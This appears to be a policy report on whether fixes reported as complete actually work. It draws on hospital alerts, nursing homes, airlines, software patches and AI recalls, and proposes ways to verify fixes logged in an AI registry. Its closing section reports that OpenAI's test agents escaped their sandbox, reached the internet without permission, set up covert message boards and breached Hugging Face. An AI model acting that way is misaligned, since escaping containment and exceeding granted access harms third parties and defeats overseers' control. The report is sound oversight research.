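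**The new audit rules did not clearly change how many factories filed reports.** About 30% filed none in a given year, although the regulator could close a factory for not filing. Among the factories that did file, the new rules had a smaller effect on pollution, and it was not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that the dirtiest factories under the old rules avoided filing. Better testers would therefore improve the records in a registry but would not add the failures that developers leave out.

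The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show which ones mattered. Reported pollution jumped at the treated factories just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Higher fees alone would probably have achieved little, because an auditor could have kept the extra money and still made up the readings. A registry that only set up a central fund for testers might not get the same result.

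An AI registry could copy most of the arrangement by assigning the tester, paying from a fund that developers fill in advance, and having a second tester repeat a fifth of the work. The repeat tests matter because a tester who is unlikely to be caught may skip the work, just as a developer may be tempted to claim a false fix. In Gujarat, the arrangement cost about $1,300 per factory, including the pollution controls, against estimated benefits of $7,300. Duflo and colleagues describe both figures as far from definitive.

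Other conditions would be harder to reproduce. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and far fewer organisations can test a frontier model. Testers also need time to learn a developer's systems, so assignments would have to last longer than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits. Surprise visits are difficult when the model runs on the developer's own computers and the developer can recognise the tester's account. Gujarat's regulator also had the power to impose serious penalties, and had cut off the utilities of about one factory in ten during the year before the study.

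### Telling the owner about a flaw

Security researchers can scan the internet for vulnerable machines, warn a random selection of the owners, and scan again to see who fixed the problem. This lets them measure whether telling an organisation about a flaw is enough to get it fixed.

In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) randomly varied whom they warned about three security problems: industrial control equipment that anyone on the internet could reach, firewalls that left some connections open, and servers that attackers were using to flood other sites with traffic. They sent some warnings to the network operator's listed contact for abuse complaints, some to the affected country's national computer emergency team (CERT), and some to the American team, US-CERT, with a request to pass them on.

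Telling the operator directly, with full details in the message, worked best. Li (2019), in *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale*, gives the early results for two of the problems:

| Contacts that had fixed something after two days | Industrial equipment | Firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| Operator told directly, in detail | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| National CERT told | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| US-CERT told | 1.0% | 1.4% |

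After two weeks, the operators who got the detailed message had fixed the industrial equipment at three times the rate of operators who received no warning, and the firewalls at 2.4 times the rate. The firewall comparison is weaker because it had no control group. The researchers felt obliged to warn everybody, so they used the weeks before the warnings as the baseline. No type of warning made a significant difference for the servers involved in attacks. Earlier campaigns had already warned many of their operators, and those who were left may have been the least attentive.

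Even the best result was a repair rate of at most 18%. That figure is generous because Li and colleagues counted a contact as having acted if it fixed any one of its machines, and their scans could not always distinguish a repaired machine from one that had gone offline. They also found that many repairs were only partial and that repeat warnings did not lead to more repairs.

Sending warnings through US-CERT was statistically no better than sending none. Li suspects that the agency never passed the warnings on, and one national team that should have received them said it had heard nothing. An exchange that receives reports about its members' flaws could avoid this by requiring each affected member to confirm receipt and by recording the date.

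In Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, the sample was 44,790 vulnerable websites. Most ran outdated versions of WordPress, a popular publishing program, for which a corrected version already existed. The other 925 were well-known sites with flaws of their own that would let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, and their owners probably did not know. The researchers split both sets at random into five equal groups, sent warnings to four of them in January 2016, and followed up with two reminders. About a month later, the results were as follows:

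| Who received the warning | WordPress sites fixed (of 8,773) | Other sites fixed (of 185) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 23.3% | 2.2% |
| Standard addresses, such as "webmaster" | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| The domain's registered contact | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| The hosting company | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| CERTs and similar bodies | 25.9% | 16.8% |

For WordPress, the best notification channel raised the share of sites that lost the flaw by only 3.2 percentage points. USENIX's *Errata Slip* gives the same result as a corrected increase of 13.8%, which sounds much larger because it is relative to the unwarned group. Nearly a quarter of the unwarned sites lost the flaw anyway. At least 1,134 of them moved to a newer version, and another 360 went offline or stopped using WordPress. If the researchers had warned every site, they might have credited these changes to the warnings. A registry has the same problem, because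 some of the fixes it records would have happened without it.

The warnings had a much larger effect on the other sites, where no ready-made update existed and almost nobody made a repair without being told. A small part of the difference comes from nine warned sites that used the same faulty script from an outside supplier and all became safe on the day the supplier corrected it. Without them, the average for the warned sites would be about 11% instead of 12.6%, still far above the 2.2% for unwarned sites. Similarly, one AI developer's repair can protect every product built on its model.

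Notifying through CERTs worked best for these sites but badly in the experiment by Li and colleagues, so whether it helps to go through an intermediary depends on whether the intermediary does its job.

Stock and colleagues could confirm receipt of only 2,064 of their 35,832 reports (5.8%). When a site's owner read the report, they fixed the problem about 40% of the time. In the other experiment, fewer than 40% of the contacts who visited the researchers' information page fixed anything. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) reports that finding the right contact for thousands of organisations is still difficult.

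A registry covering a handful of AI developers would not have this difficulty, because it could agree on a named contact at each one. The 40% of owners who fixed the flaw by the end of the study, among those who knew about it, is therefore a better guide to AI than the overall repair rates. It may still be too high for an average recipient, since people who open a security report are probably more conscientious than those who ignore it. But a frontier developer has many more engineers than a typical website, so a missing repair is more likely to reflect a choice than a lack of skill.

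Adding a consequence seems to help. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied users whose vulnerable devices had been quarantined, which restricted their internet connection. Of the quarantined users, 87% fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who only got an email. Quarantined users could release themselves at any time, so even a mild penalty may have been enough to get their attention. More than half of the users who heard nothing also appeared to fix the problem, partly because many of the vulnerable servers were only online for a short time. Customers could put similar pressure on an AI developer by switching off the affected feature until a tester had verified the fix.

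### Publishing the flaw

All these warnings were private. The best-known evidence on publicity is a statistical comparison by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They used records from the CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing house for software flaws, and from the website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. Publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

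Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a vendor has a 2% chance of patching a secret flaw on each day it remains unpatched. After 30 days, 55% of such flaws would still be unpatched. If publication raised the daily chance to 5%, only 21% would be.

Nobody chose at random which flaws to publish, so other differences between published and unpublished flaws may explain part of the effect. A finder might publish after hearing that a patch is nearly ready, or because attackers are already using the flaw, which would hurry the vendor anyway. The comparison may also understate the benefit of publicity, because it would count a patch that a vendor hurried out before an agreed publication date as one released without disclosure.

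The study measured how fast vendors released patches, not whether the patches worked. Faster release can lower a patch's quality, as with the first Log4j patch, so fixes still need testing after a flaw is published. The closest AI counterpart also lacked random assignment. It was a re-audit of facial analysis products after researchers had publicly named some of their makers.

Publicity should work better for AI than for other software in one respect, because a developer that runs its own model can update it for every user at once, while a software patch protects only the customers who install it. But publicity works partly through embarrassment and lost sales, and both depend on customers having an alternative. If every leading model has the same flaw, publishing it may put little pressure on any single developer.

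### Testing a registry on a handful of companies

The Gujarat experiment divided 473 factories into two groups. With six frontier developers, a researcher could randomly place three in a registry and leave three out, but there are only 20 ways to choose the three. Even if the registry had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that its members would be the three best performers. One unusual company could also decide the result.

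Assigning individual fixes at random would work better. Suppose developers report 80 fixes as complete. The registry picks 40 at random and sends them to testers that it chooses and pays, while the developers choose and pay the testers for the other 40. A separate team then retests all 80. If developer-paid testers wrongly passed 29% of fixes and registry-paid testers wrongly passed 5%, as in Gujarat, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would need more fixes if the true difference were smaller, or if fixes from the same developer tended to succeed or fail together.

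Testers who worked on both sets might become more careful with both, which would make the registry's effect look smaller than it was. There is a hint of this in Gujarat, where audit firms became more accurate at factories under the old rules when the colleges had recently checked one of their clients.

Such a trial would show whether independent testers give more accurate results, but not whether tracking fixes makes developers report fewer failures. To test that, the registry could randomly choose some categories of failure to follow up on a year before the others. If reports of leaked data fell once follow-up began while reports of deleted files held steady, developers might be withholding reports of leaks to avoid follow-up. The registry would then need independent tests to rule out a real decline in leaks.

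## What auditors found when they checked fixes reported as complete

English hospitals, American nursing homes and American airlines all tell an outside body how they have fixed a known safety problem, or how they plan to. Auditors have checked some of these reports by looking for the fix, or at least for proof of it. The reports were mostly accurate when the fix was to lock away a dangerous drug and pharmacists were in charge. They were much less reliable when many people had to change how they worked, or when the outside body accepted a plan as proof that the work was done.

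A closed record can be false in four ways:

- **No action**: nobody changed anything.
- **Action on paper only**: the organisation wrote a plan or a policy, but its staff went on working as before.
- **Action in some places only**: one ward, site or product got the fix and others did not.
- **Action that did not remove the cause**: the organisation did what it promised, but the failure could still happen.

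### Closing a record on a promise

Since 2004 the English health service has sent safety alerts electronically to its trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. A liaison officer at each trust reports when work on an alert has started and finished, or marks the alert as not relevant. For *A Multi-Method Study of the Uptake of Advice, Directives and Guidelines* (2007), Lowson, Lankshear and colleagues visited 41 health-service organisations to see what had happened to 11 alerts. At the 20 acute trusts among them, which run general hospitals, the researchers interviewed staff and inspected equipment on 170 wards.

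Some liaison officers said they had to close alerts without clearly knowing that anyone had acted. Others had to close them based on what managers intended to do. In some trusts that ran community services, officers closed alerts so soon after receiving them that they had probably only passed them on. When officers said they had audited an alert, they usually meant that every manager had replied.

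An alert in May 2005 warned that manufacturers had changed the instructions for needle-free connectors, the small valves through which nurses give drugs into a vein. Lowson and colleagues could identify only three acute trusts that acted on it. Most trusts had marked the alert as not relevant because nobody recognised the device's formal name. Nurses called the connectors "bungs" or "bionectors", and 63% of ward managers said they used them. A company could make the same mistake in an AI registry and honestly report that a flaw does not affect its product. A test that anyone can run, like the one in the earlier example of three developers, would catch this mistake better than a written description.

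Another trust had only nominally acted on an alert about nasogastric tubes, which carry liquid food through the nose to the stomach and can kill a patient if the tip ends up in a lung. In February 2005 the National Patient Safety Agency told hospitals to check the tube's position by testing fluid from it with pH paper, and to stop using the "whoosh test", in which a nurse blows air down the tube and listens for it. Staff at this trust told the researchers throughout the visit that a specialist nurse had put them well ahead of the alert. But the trust's policy, displayed on every ward, still recommended the whoosh test, and because the word "not" was missing, it instructed nurses to rely on that test alone.

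**Nursing homes.** State inspectors check American nursing homes on behalf of the federal government. When they find a deficiency, such as a medication error, the home normally has to submit a correction plan. For all but the mildest deficiencies, the state must then verify the correction before it certifies the home. The inspector general of the US health department audited how nine states did this. In each state, the auditors randomly sampled 70 less serious and 30 more serious deficiencies from a single year between 2012 and 2016. They then searched the state's files for evidence that someone had confirmed each correction.

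HHS OIG's *CMS Guidance to State Survey Agencies on Verifying Correction of Deficiencies* (2019) found that two of the nine states had verified corrections properly. The other seven lacked sufficient evidence of correction for 326 of their 700 sampled deficiencies, or 47%. The share was 60% for less serious deficiencies and 15% for more serious ones, for which the rules require an inspector to return in person.

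Six of the seven states routinely accepted a home's plan as confirmation that less serious deficiencies had been corrected, although the federal manual describes a plan as only the home's "allegation of compliance". In one case, a nursing assistant had physically restrained a resident. The home's plan listed dismissing the assistant and retraining the staff, but the state had no documents showing that the home had done either. Three states also blamed faults in the software they used to store evidence.

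The auditors reviewed the states' files and did not visit the homes. The 47% is therefore the share of corrections that the states could not show they had properly verified, and the homes may have made many of them. No one can sort these cases into the four types without the missing evidence of whether a home did nothing, wrote a policy or solved the problem.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had settled what counted as verification. In 2013 the federal agency in charge told the auditors that states had to gather enough information to show that a deficiency had been corrected. The agency later said states could verify less serious corrections from the plan alone. Even evidence the manual accepts can be weak. A sign-in sheet shows that staff attended training, but not that they stopped restraining residents. An AI registry would need to state in advance what evidence it requires at each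 level of severity, and a developer's description of its new filter should not be enough at any level.

Under a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) programme, an American airline can avoid a fine for breaking a safety rule if it reports the violation and proposes a "comprehensive fix" that an FAA inspector accepts. *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014), an audit by the transport department's inspector general (DOT OIG), found that the FAA had become better at ensuring that airlines' reports met the programme's requirements. But the FAA did not make sure that airlines fully carried out their fixes or check whether the fixes were adequate. It also did not require airlines to identify the root cause of a violation, and without knowing the cause, an inspector can hardly judge whether a fix would remove it.

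DOT OIG (2015) also reviewed closed cases in a smaller programme for hazardous cargo. FAA guidance for that programme describes a self-audit meant to ensure that the fix prevents a recurrence, but DOT OIG reported that the FAA lacked the training, guidance and oversight to ensure that airlines' fixes were effective. The FAA said it had too few reports to look for trends, with only 121 between 2006 and late 2013. A registry covering a handful of AI developers may be just as small, but its staff could check every fix.

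Both reviews concern the FAA's checks, so they don't show how many promised fixes the airlines failed to make. More recent audits show why such checks go wrong. Behm (2026) told Congress, in testimony about the inspector general's work, that the FAA had no formal process for handling open cases when managers changed at the office that oversees SkyWest, a regional airline. As a result, the office lost institutional knowledge and took longer to resolve violations. Newsday reported that inspectors at the offices that oversee United Airlines said their managers had told them to do some inspections virtually when there was no staff or money for travel. FAA policy was to postpone those inspections. Anyone reading "inspected" in a file would assume a visit, so a registry should record how someone checked a fix as well as who did it.

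US federal agencies have a similar problem with their own computer security. They list known security weaknesses and planned repairs in documents called plans of action and milestones. In several annual audits, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs has recommended that officials obtain proper documentation before closing an item. The repetition suggests that the department's fix for poorly documented closures did not last either.

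### Fixing some places and not others

All 20 acute trusts in the study by Lowson and colleagues claimed to have carried out the instructions in the 2005 alert on feeding tubes. The researchers found pH paper on only 36% of wards. On 9%, they found litmus paper, which hospitals had been instructed to stop using.

The study's summary contradicts the 36% figure by saying that most wards had pH paper, and some wards rarely fed anyone through a tube, so the figure does not show that 64% of wards were unsafe. Other results suggest that practice had only partly changed. When asked how they checked a tube before each feed, 49% of the ward staff named pH paper and 17% said they did not test at all. Of the 130 who answered a question about which readings were safe, 31% did not know and 4% gave a range that would allow feeding into a lung.

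A second alert in 2005 concerned patients with a latex allergy. Resuscitation bags, mattresses and blood-pressure cuffs can all contain latex, but many people thought the alert was about the risk that latex gloves pose to staff, which hospitals had already dealt with. Only 48% of the ward areas had a resuscitation bag marked latex-free. Managers at some trusts described boxes of latex-free equipment that the researchers could not find on the ward. At one trust, the boxes had been in a storeroom until staff handed them out the day before the visit.

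Partial fixes can last for years. In December 2018, staff at an English hospital gave a 26-year-old man about 1.45 litres of liquid food through a tube that had gone into his lungs. A pH test had seemed to confirm that the tube was in his stomach. National investigators found several types of pH strip at the trust, including uncertified ones that hospitals should have removed under national guidance, according to HSSIB's *Placement of nasogastric tubes*. Manufacturers use different colour scales, so a nurse can misread a strip by comparing it with the wrong box. The trust checked its other clinical areas for uncertified strips after the accident.

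Removed items can also come back. Sherwood Forest Hospitals' *Nasogastric tube misplacement* (2017), a form on which the trust assessed its own compliance, mentions an incident elsewhere that hospitals were meant to learn from. A hospital had reintroduced unsafe stock, and nobody noticed until after a patient had received food or drugs through a misplaced tube.

Such gaps arise partly because managers hand parts of an alert to different people and nobody checks the whole. NHS England's *Never Events Thematic Review* (2019) describes this as "an uncoordinated delegation of tasks". At one trust, three senior managers named three different people or departments when asked who had led the work on latex. Mergers made the problem worse, because the organisations that joined had often handled earlier alerts differently. Lowson and colleagues suggested that some closed alerts might have to be reopened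 after a merger.

An AI developer that can update its model for every user at once should find this kind of failure easier to avoid. But the same model may run in a chat app, a coding agent and other companies' products, each with its own filters and permissions, so a developer could fix the chat app and forget the agent. Recording a separate status for each product would show which ones had been fixed, if someone tested each one.

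### Completing the fix but leaving the cause

By 2013 English hospitals had received four national alerts about feeding tubes. They still reported 95 incidents between September 2011 and March 2016 in which fluid or drugs had gone into a patient's lungs or the space around them, according to NHS Improvement's *Patient Safety Alert Stage 2 NG tube resource set* (2019). The patient later died in 32 of these incidents, although many had already been critically ill and the tube was not always clearly the cause. Hospitals used more than three million tubes in that time, so they reported fewer than 1 incident per 30,000 tubes.

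The most common error was misreading an X-ray. The doctors who did so did not appear to have had the training that a 2011 alert required, so their hospitals had probably never completed the fix. In July 2016, NHS Improvement therefore addressed a fifth alert to trust boards instead of front-line staff. It asked each board to put a named director in charge, assess whether the trust had reliable systems for the earlier safety checks, and publish the main findings.

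The national investigators who studied the 2018 accident found a deeper problem. Nothing physically prevents staff from feeding a patient through a tube in the lung, and every alert relied on people carrying out a check correctly. The pH test does not work if the nurse cannot draw fluid from the tube, and some trained staff still misread X-rays. A hospital could therefore complete every listed action, report this truthfully and still have the same accident.

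Many AI fixes also depend on behaviour. A developer whose agent deleted a customer's data might instruct it never to touch live databases, just as a hospital might retrain its nurses, but the agent could still fail to follow the instruction. Taking away the agent's password removes its means of doing the damage even if it doesn't follow instructions.

Research on software patches gives some estimates of how often fixes that were made fell short. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, analysed more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software. They estimated that about 7% of security fixes did not completely remove the vulnerability and about 5% caused new problems. The true share of incomplete fixes is probably higher, because an incomplete patch that nobody has noticed is counted as a good one.

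Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, reviewed the 24 previously unknown flaws that attackers were caught using in 2020. Six were closely related to flaws already made public. In some cases, attackers had to change only a line or two of their old code to make it work again. In its review of 2022, Google found that 17 of 41 flaws, or 41%, were variants of ones already made public.

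These percentages are the share of successful attacks that used a flaw related to an earlier one. Because they count attacks rather than patches, and include cases where the vendor fixed one mistake properly and left a similar one elsewhere, they don't measure how often patches fail. They do show that attackers study patches for what the vendor missed. People who try to defeat an AI model's safeguards can do the same, which is another reason to test more than the original attack.

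### Reports that proved accurate

In 2002 the National Patient Safety Agency told hospitals to restrict concentrated potassium chloride, which can kill a patient if a nurse mistakes it for salt water. Lankshear, Sheldon and colleagues began checking hospitals a week after the deadline (*Evaluation of the implementation of the alert*, 2005). They searched drug cupboards, trolleys and preparation rooms in 207 clinical areas at 20 trusts, and compared managers' claims with policies, memos and minutes. They confirmed all the managers' claims.

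The researchers found unauthorised stock in 5 of the 207 areas, which they report as 98% compliance. The trusts had allowed 82 of those areas to keep the drug, so a stricter measure is 5 of the remaining 125, or 4% non-compliance. That is still a very good result, especially since four of the five were types of unit that the national guidance or other trusts allowed to keep it. Record-keeping was worse than the reported 90% compliance. The researchers found errors in 20 areas, but only 87 areas had any of the drug to record, so the error rate among those was 23%.

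Lankshear and colleagues attribute the success partly to the kind of change required. Hospitals had to remove the drug from most cupboards, and pharmacists, who controlled the supply, had often wanted to do so already. Nineteen of the 20 trusts had taken some steps before the alert. Only 30% of the junior doctors interviewed had heard of it, but this mattered less once most wards no longer kept the drug. The researchers finished within three months of the deadline, too soon to tell whether wards would start stocking the drug again.

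Lowson and colleagues found a similar success with methotrexate, which comes in 2.5 and 10 milligram tablets. Of the 20 acute trusts, 17 reported that they had stopped using the larger tablet to prevent accidental overdoses, and the others had specific reasons for keeping it. Pharmacists again led the work. They also ran nearly all the audits in the study that checked what staff did rather than who had replied to an email. The change was harder to maintain outside hospitals, where family doctors work independently. In one area, prescribing data showed that a practice had started using the larger tablets again soon after a round of compliance visits.

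The closest AI equivalents are fixes that remove something, such as revoking a credential or disconnecting a tool. Developers' own reports are likely to be most reliable for these. A registry that can't check every fix could therefore start with those that depend on a model or many staff behaving differently.

### Open records can be wrong too

Audits have also found work that the official record left out. England's care regulator, the CQC, wrote to 30 trusts that the alert system listed as having each failed to carry out 10 or more alerts over six years. Most could show that they had taken significant action. The patients' charity AvMA (2011) pointed out that the system depends entirely on what trusts enter, and that some may never have recorded work they had finished.

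Registry entries can stay open after the organisation they describe has ceased to exist. NHS England's *Alerts issued before November 2018 not declared complete on CAS* (2021) lists the 2016 feeding-tube alert as outstanding at North Essex Partnership, a mental health trust that had merged into another in April 2017, shortly before the alert's deadline.

Asking staff can also be misleading. Lowson and colleagues found that only 45% of the staff they interviewed thought they had latex-free oxygen masks and drip lines, but more than 70% of the wards had them.

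A falling number of overdue fixes is weak evidence of progress. *An organisation losing its memory?* (Cousins, 2020) reports that overdue alerts in England fell from 2,124 in February 2010 to 141 in January 2014 and 64 in March 2019. Hospitals may well have improved, but the health service was also issuing fewer alerts, and the count relied on what trusts declared. After Cousins sent questions to the 44 trusts responsible for the remaining 64, the number dropped to 35 by July, though some of those trusts may have submitted the form without finishing the work.

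A few trusts changed an alert from compliant back to non-compliant after a new incident or a repeat audit. Their figures looked worse because they had checked again. An AI registry should therefore count developers' self-reported reversals separately from those that outsiders discover.

### Why these rates are not industry averages

Each result depends on who chose the cases and what the auditors counted as a failure:

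| Audit | Share that failed | What failure means here | How the sample arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium chloride, 20 trusts | 4% of areas not allowed to hold it | Drug present | 20 of 37 invited trusts took part |
| Needle-free connectors, 20 trusts | About 85% of trusts | No action identified | About a third of organisations approached took part |
| Nursing homes, seven states | 47% of deficiencies | No sufficient evidence of verification | Random within each state, leaving out two states that passed |
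| Open-source patches | About 7% of fixes | Flaw not fully removed | Fixes for publicly recorded flaws |

Inspectors general usually audit where they expect problems or where Congress has told them to look. The 47% also leaves out the two states that did well. If neither state had any failures, the share across all nine would be 36%. Because the auditors sampled fixed numbers of serious and less serious deficiencies, neither percentage is an estimate for all nursing homes. Their estimates for the seven states ranged from 5% to 92%, so an average would be a poor guide to any one state, and the same could be true of an average across six AI developers.

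The hospital studies could err in the other direction. Trusts volunteered, though some did so because they thought their systems were poor and wanted help. They knew which alerts the researchers would ask about and, in the study by Lowson and colleagues, chose the wards. At a few trusts, someone appeared to have briefed senior managers before the visit. The Gujarat pollution experiment avoided this problem by using unannounced visits.

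A registry can target suspicious fixes and still estimate the overall failure rate fairly if it also checks a random sample of the rest. Suppose it has 1,000 closed records, of which 100 look suspicious because of a complaint or an unusually quick closure. Testers check all 100 and find that 40 of the fixes do not work. They also check a random 100 of the other 900 and find 5 failures, which suggests about 45 among the 900. The estimated total is 85 false closures in 1,000, or 8.5%. This falls between the 40% a journalist would report from the suspicious cases alone and the 5% a developer would cite from the random sample.

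## AI systems examined after a fix was announced

Outsiders have checked some fixes to AI systems too. The best public records concern cars, because American recall rules cover driving software as well as brakes and airbags. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must describe the defect and its remedy in a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The manufacturer then reports each quarter how many vehicles have received the remedy, and NHTSA publishes the count. The count is self-reported and covers only whether the remedy was installed. If NHTSA doubts that a remedy works, it can open an inquiry called a recall query, as it has for Waymo and Tesla.

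### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus and stay stopped while it shows its stop signals. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after a case in Atlanta, but the fullest record comes from Austin, Texas. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the school district there has cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass illegally.

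Waymo told the district in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place, but the district's lawyers counted five more violations by 20 November. Waymo had meanwhile updated the software on 17 November and told the district that this fixed the issue, but it received its 20th citation of the school year on 1 December, according to Community Impact (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. It believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

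Waymo filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It reported that every affected vehicle already had the new software, so the recall was complete on the day it began.

The district's cameras kept recording violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24. At least 10 of the 24 came after Waymo's November letter, and at least 5 after the 17 November update. In early December, Waymo and the district ran a four-hour test in a parking lot with two Waymo cars and seven buses. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed.

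The update may still have helped. The cameras recorded as many as 19 violations in the three months before it and at least 5 in the next eight weeks, which included some school holidays. Waymo said it had seen "material improvement". Nobody has published how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus in each period, so outsiders can't work out how much the failure rate fell.

A district police official pointed out that about 98% of the drivers the district had cited that term did not get a second citation. The comparison is partly unfair to Waymo, because the same software drives its whole fleet and so meets far more school buses than any one person does. But the district was right that a citation should have led to a lasting change, and a company that controls every car's software can make one more easily than thousands of separate drivers can.

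A change to the driving software alone might not have prevented the violation on 12 January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, says that the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. A registry entry that named only the software version would have left out the remote worker, who was also part of the system.

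On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It said most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo had reported the remedy complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Most of Austin's 24 violations came before December, so NHTSA must also be counting later incidents or incidents elsewhere.

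Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car that illegally passes a school bus with no camera may never be cited. Until NHTSA finishes its inquiry, the fix is best described as reported complete but disputed.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA had investigated crashes in which drivers were using it, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars. Tesla's report said that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Its remedy, which it sent to the cars as a software update, had five parts. By May 2024, NHTSA had opened a recall query and set out its doubts in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

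| Problem | Tesla's remedy | NHTSA's specific concern |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers don't realise that automatic steering has switched off | An option that makes steering and speed control switch off together | Off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers can turn it off again |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | None listed |
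| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring just after it starts | Tesla later changed the sensitivity |
| Drivers ignore repeated warnings | One-week suspension | None listed |
| Warnings are hard to see | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in two models | None listed |

NHTSA also tested the remedy at its research centre. With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference in how the driver warnings began between cars with the remedy and cars without it. This was one preliminary test under one condition, so it does not show that the other parts of the remedy failed.

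By then NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars that had the remedy. In 9 of them, the car hit something in its path, 6 involved a loss of grip, and in 5 the driver had accidentally switched off the automated steering. The remedy therefore did not prevent every crash of the kinds NHTSA was investigating, but the number of crashes alone was not enough to tell whether it had prevented some. NHTSA also needed to know how far people had driven with Autopilot, so it asked Tesla for the weekly mileage with and without the remedy. It also asked how many drivers had switched on the optional feature.

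Tesla had released updates outside the recall, including one to reduce skidding on wet roads and one to reduce high-speed collisions in turning lanes. NHTSA asked why they were not part of the remedy. If crashes fell afterwards, the recall could be credited with a drop that these updates caused.

In January 2026, Tesla's latest quarterly figures listed 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles (98.8%) as remedied, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The figures do not measure whether the remedy prevented crashes, and they count a car as remedied even if the driver never turned on the optional feature. The letter does not establish whether the remedy worked either.

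### Facial analysis products in 2017 and 2018

An older case allows a comparison between companies that researchers had named and companies they had not. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from six countries. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

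Each company released a new version within seven months of the first test. Raji and Buolamwini then ran the same photographs through the new versions in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered.

| Company | Named in first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2018 |
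|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

IBM's result is the most useful for a registry. IBM had tested its new version on its own set of similar photographs and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the outside researchers found 17%. Each figure could be accurate for its own test, since the photographs and settings differed, but a customer who relied on IBM's figure would have expected about a fifth as many mistakes as the researchers found.

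The comparison suggests that naming companies pushed them to improve, but the named companies were not chosen at random. The study had no 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, which were not named, so those two might have improved just as much from a worse start. They could also have read about the first study, and the named companies may already have been working on better versions. The comparison covers only five companies, and the final results for IBM, which was named, and Kairos were fairly close.

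Using the same photographs made the results from the two years comparable, but the named companies knew what kind of test to expect. Testing with a private set of photographs, like the private test variations suggested earlier, would have shown whether the companies' systems had improved as much on other photographs.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, shows that staff had seen related behaviour weeks before the breach and that a fix in early July lasted less than two days.

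| Date | What happened, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the evaluation. On-call staff advised that it did not need to stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found a serious compromise, removed the agents' access and rebuilt the affected service |
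| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigated a new alert and connected its agents to the breach |

OpenAI says the team observed the activity in May but does not say that anyone stopped it, and nothing in the timeline suggests it ended before July. The first real attempt at a fix came after the outage. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had solved the problem when it resumed work.

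That belief had some support, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed on 6 July, after the rebuild. About 35 hours later, agents reached them. A tester who had only repeated the old behaviour on 6 July could have concluded in good faith that the fix worked.

Part of the trouble was that one group did not learn what another had observed. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. They treated the case as a security compromise, and the rebuild erased the board only as a side effect. If someone had opened a record of the May observation, the July responders could have seen that agents had already looked for ways around their limits, and that removing one route might not be enough.

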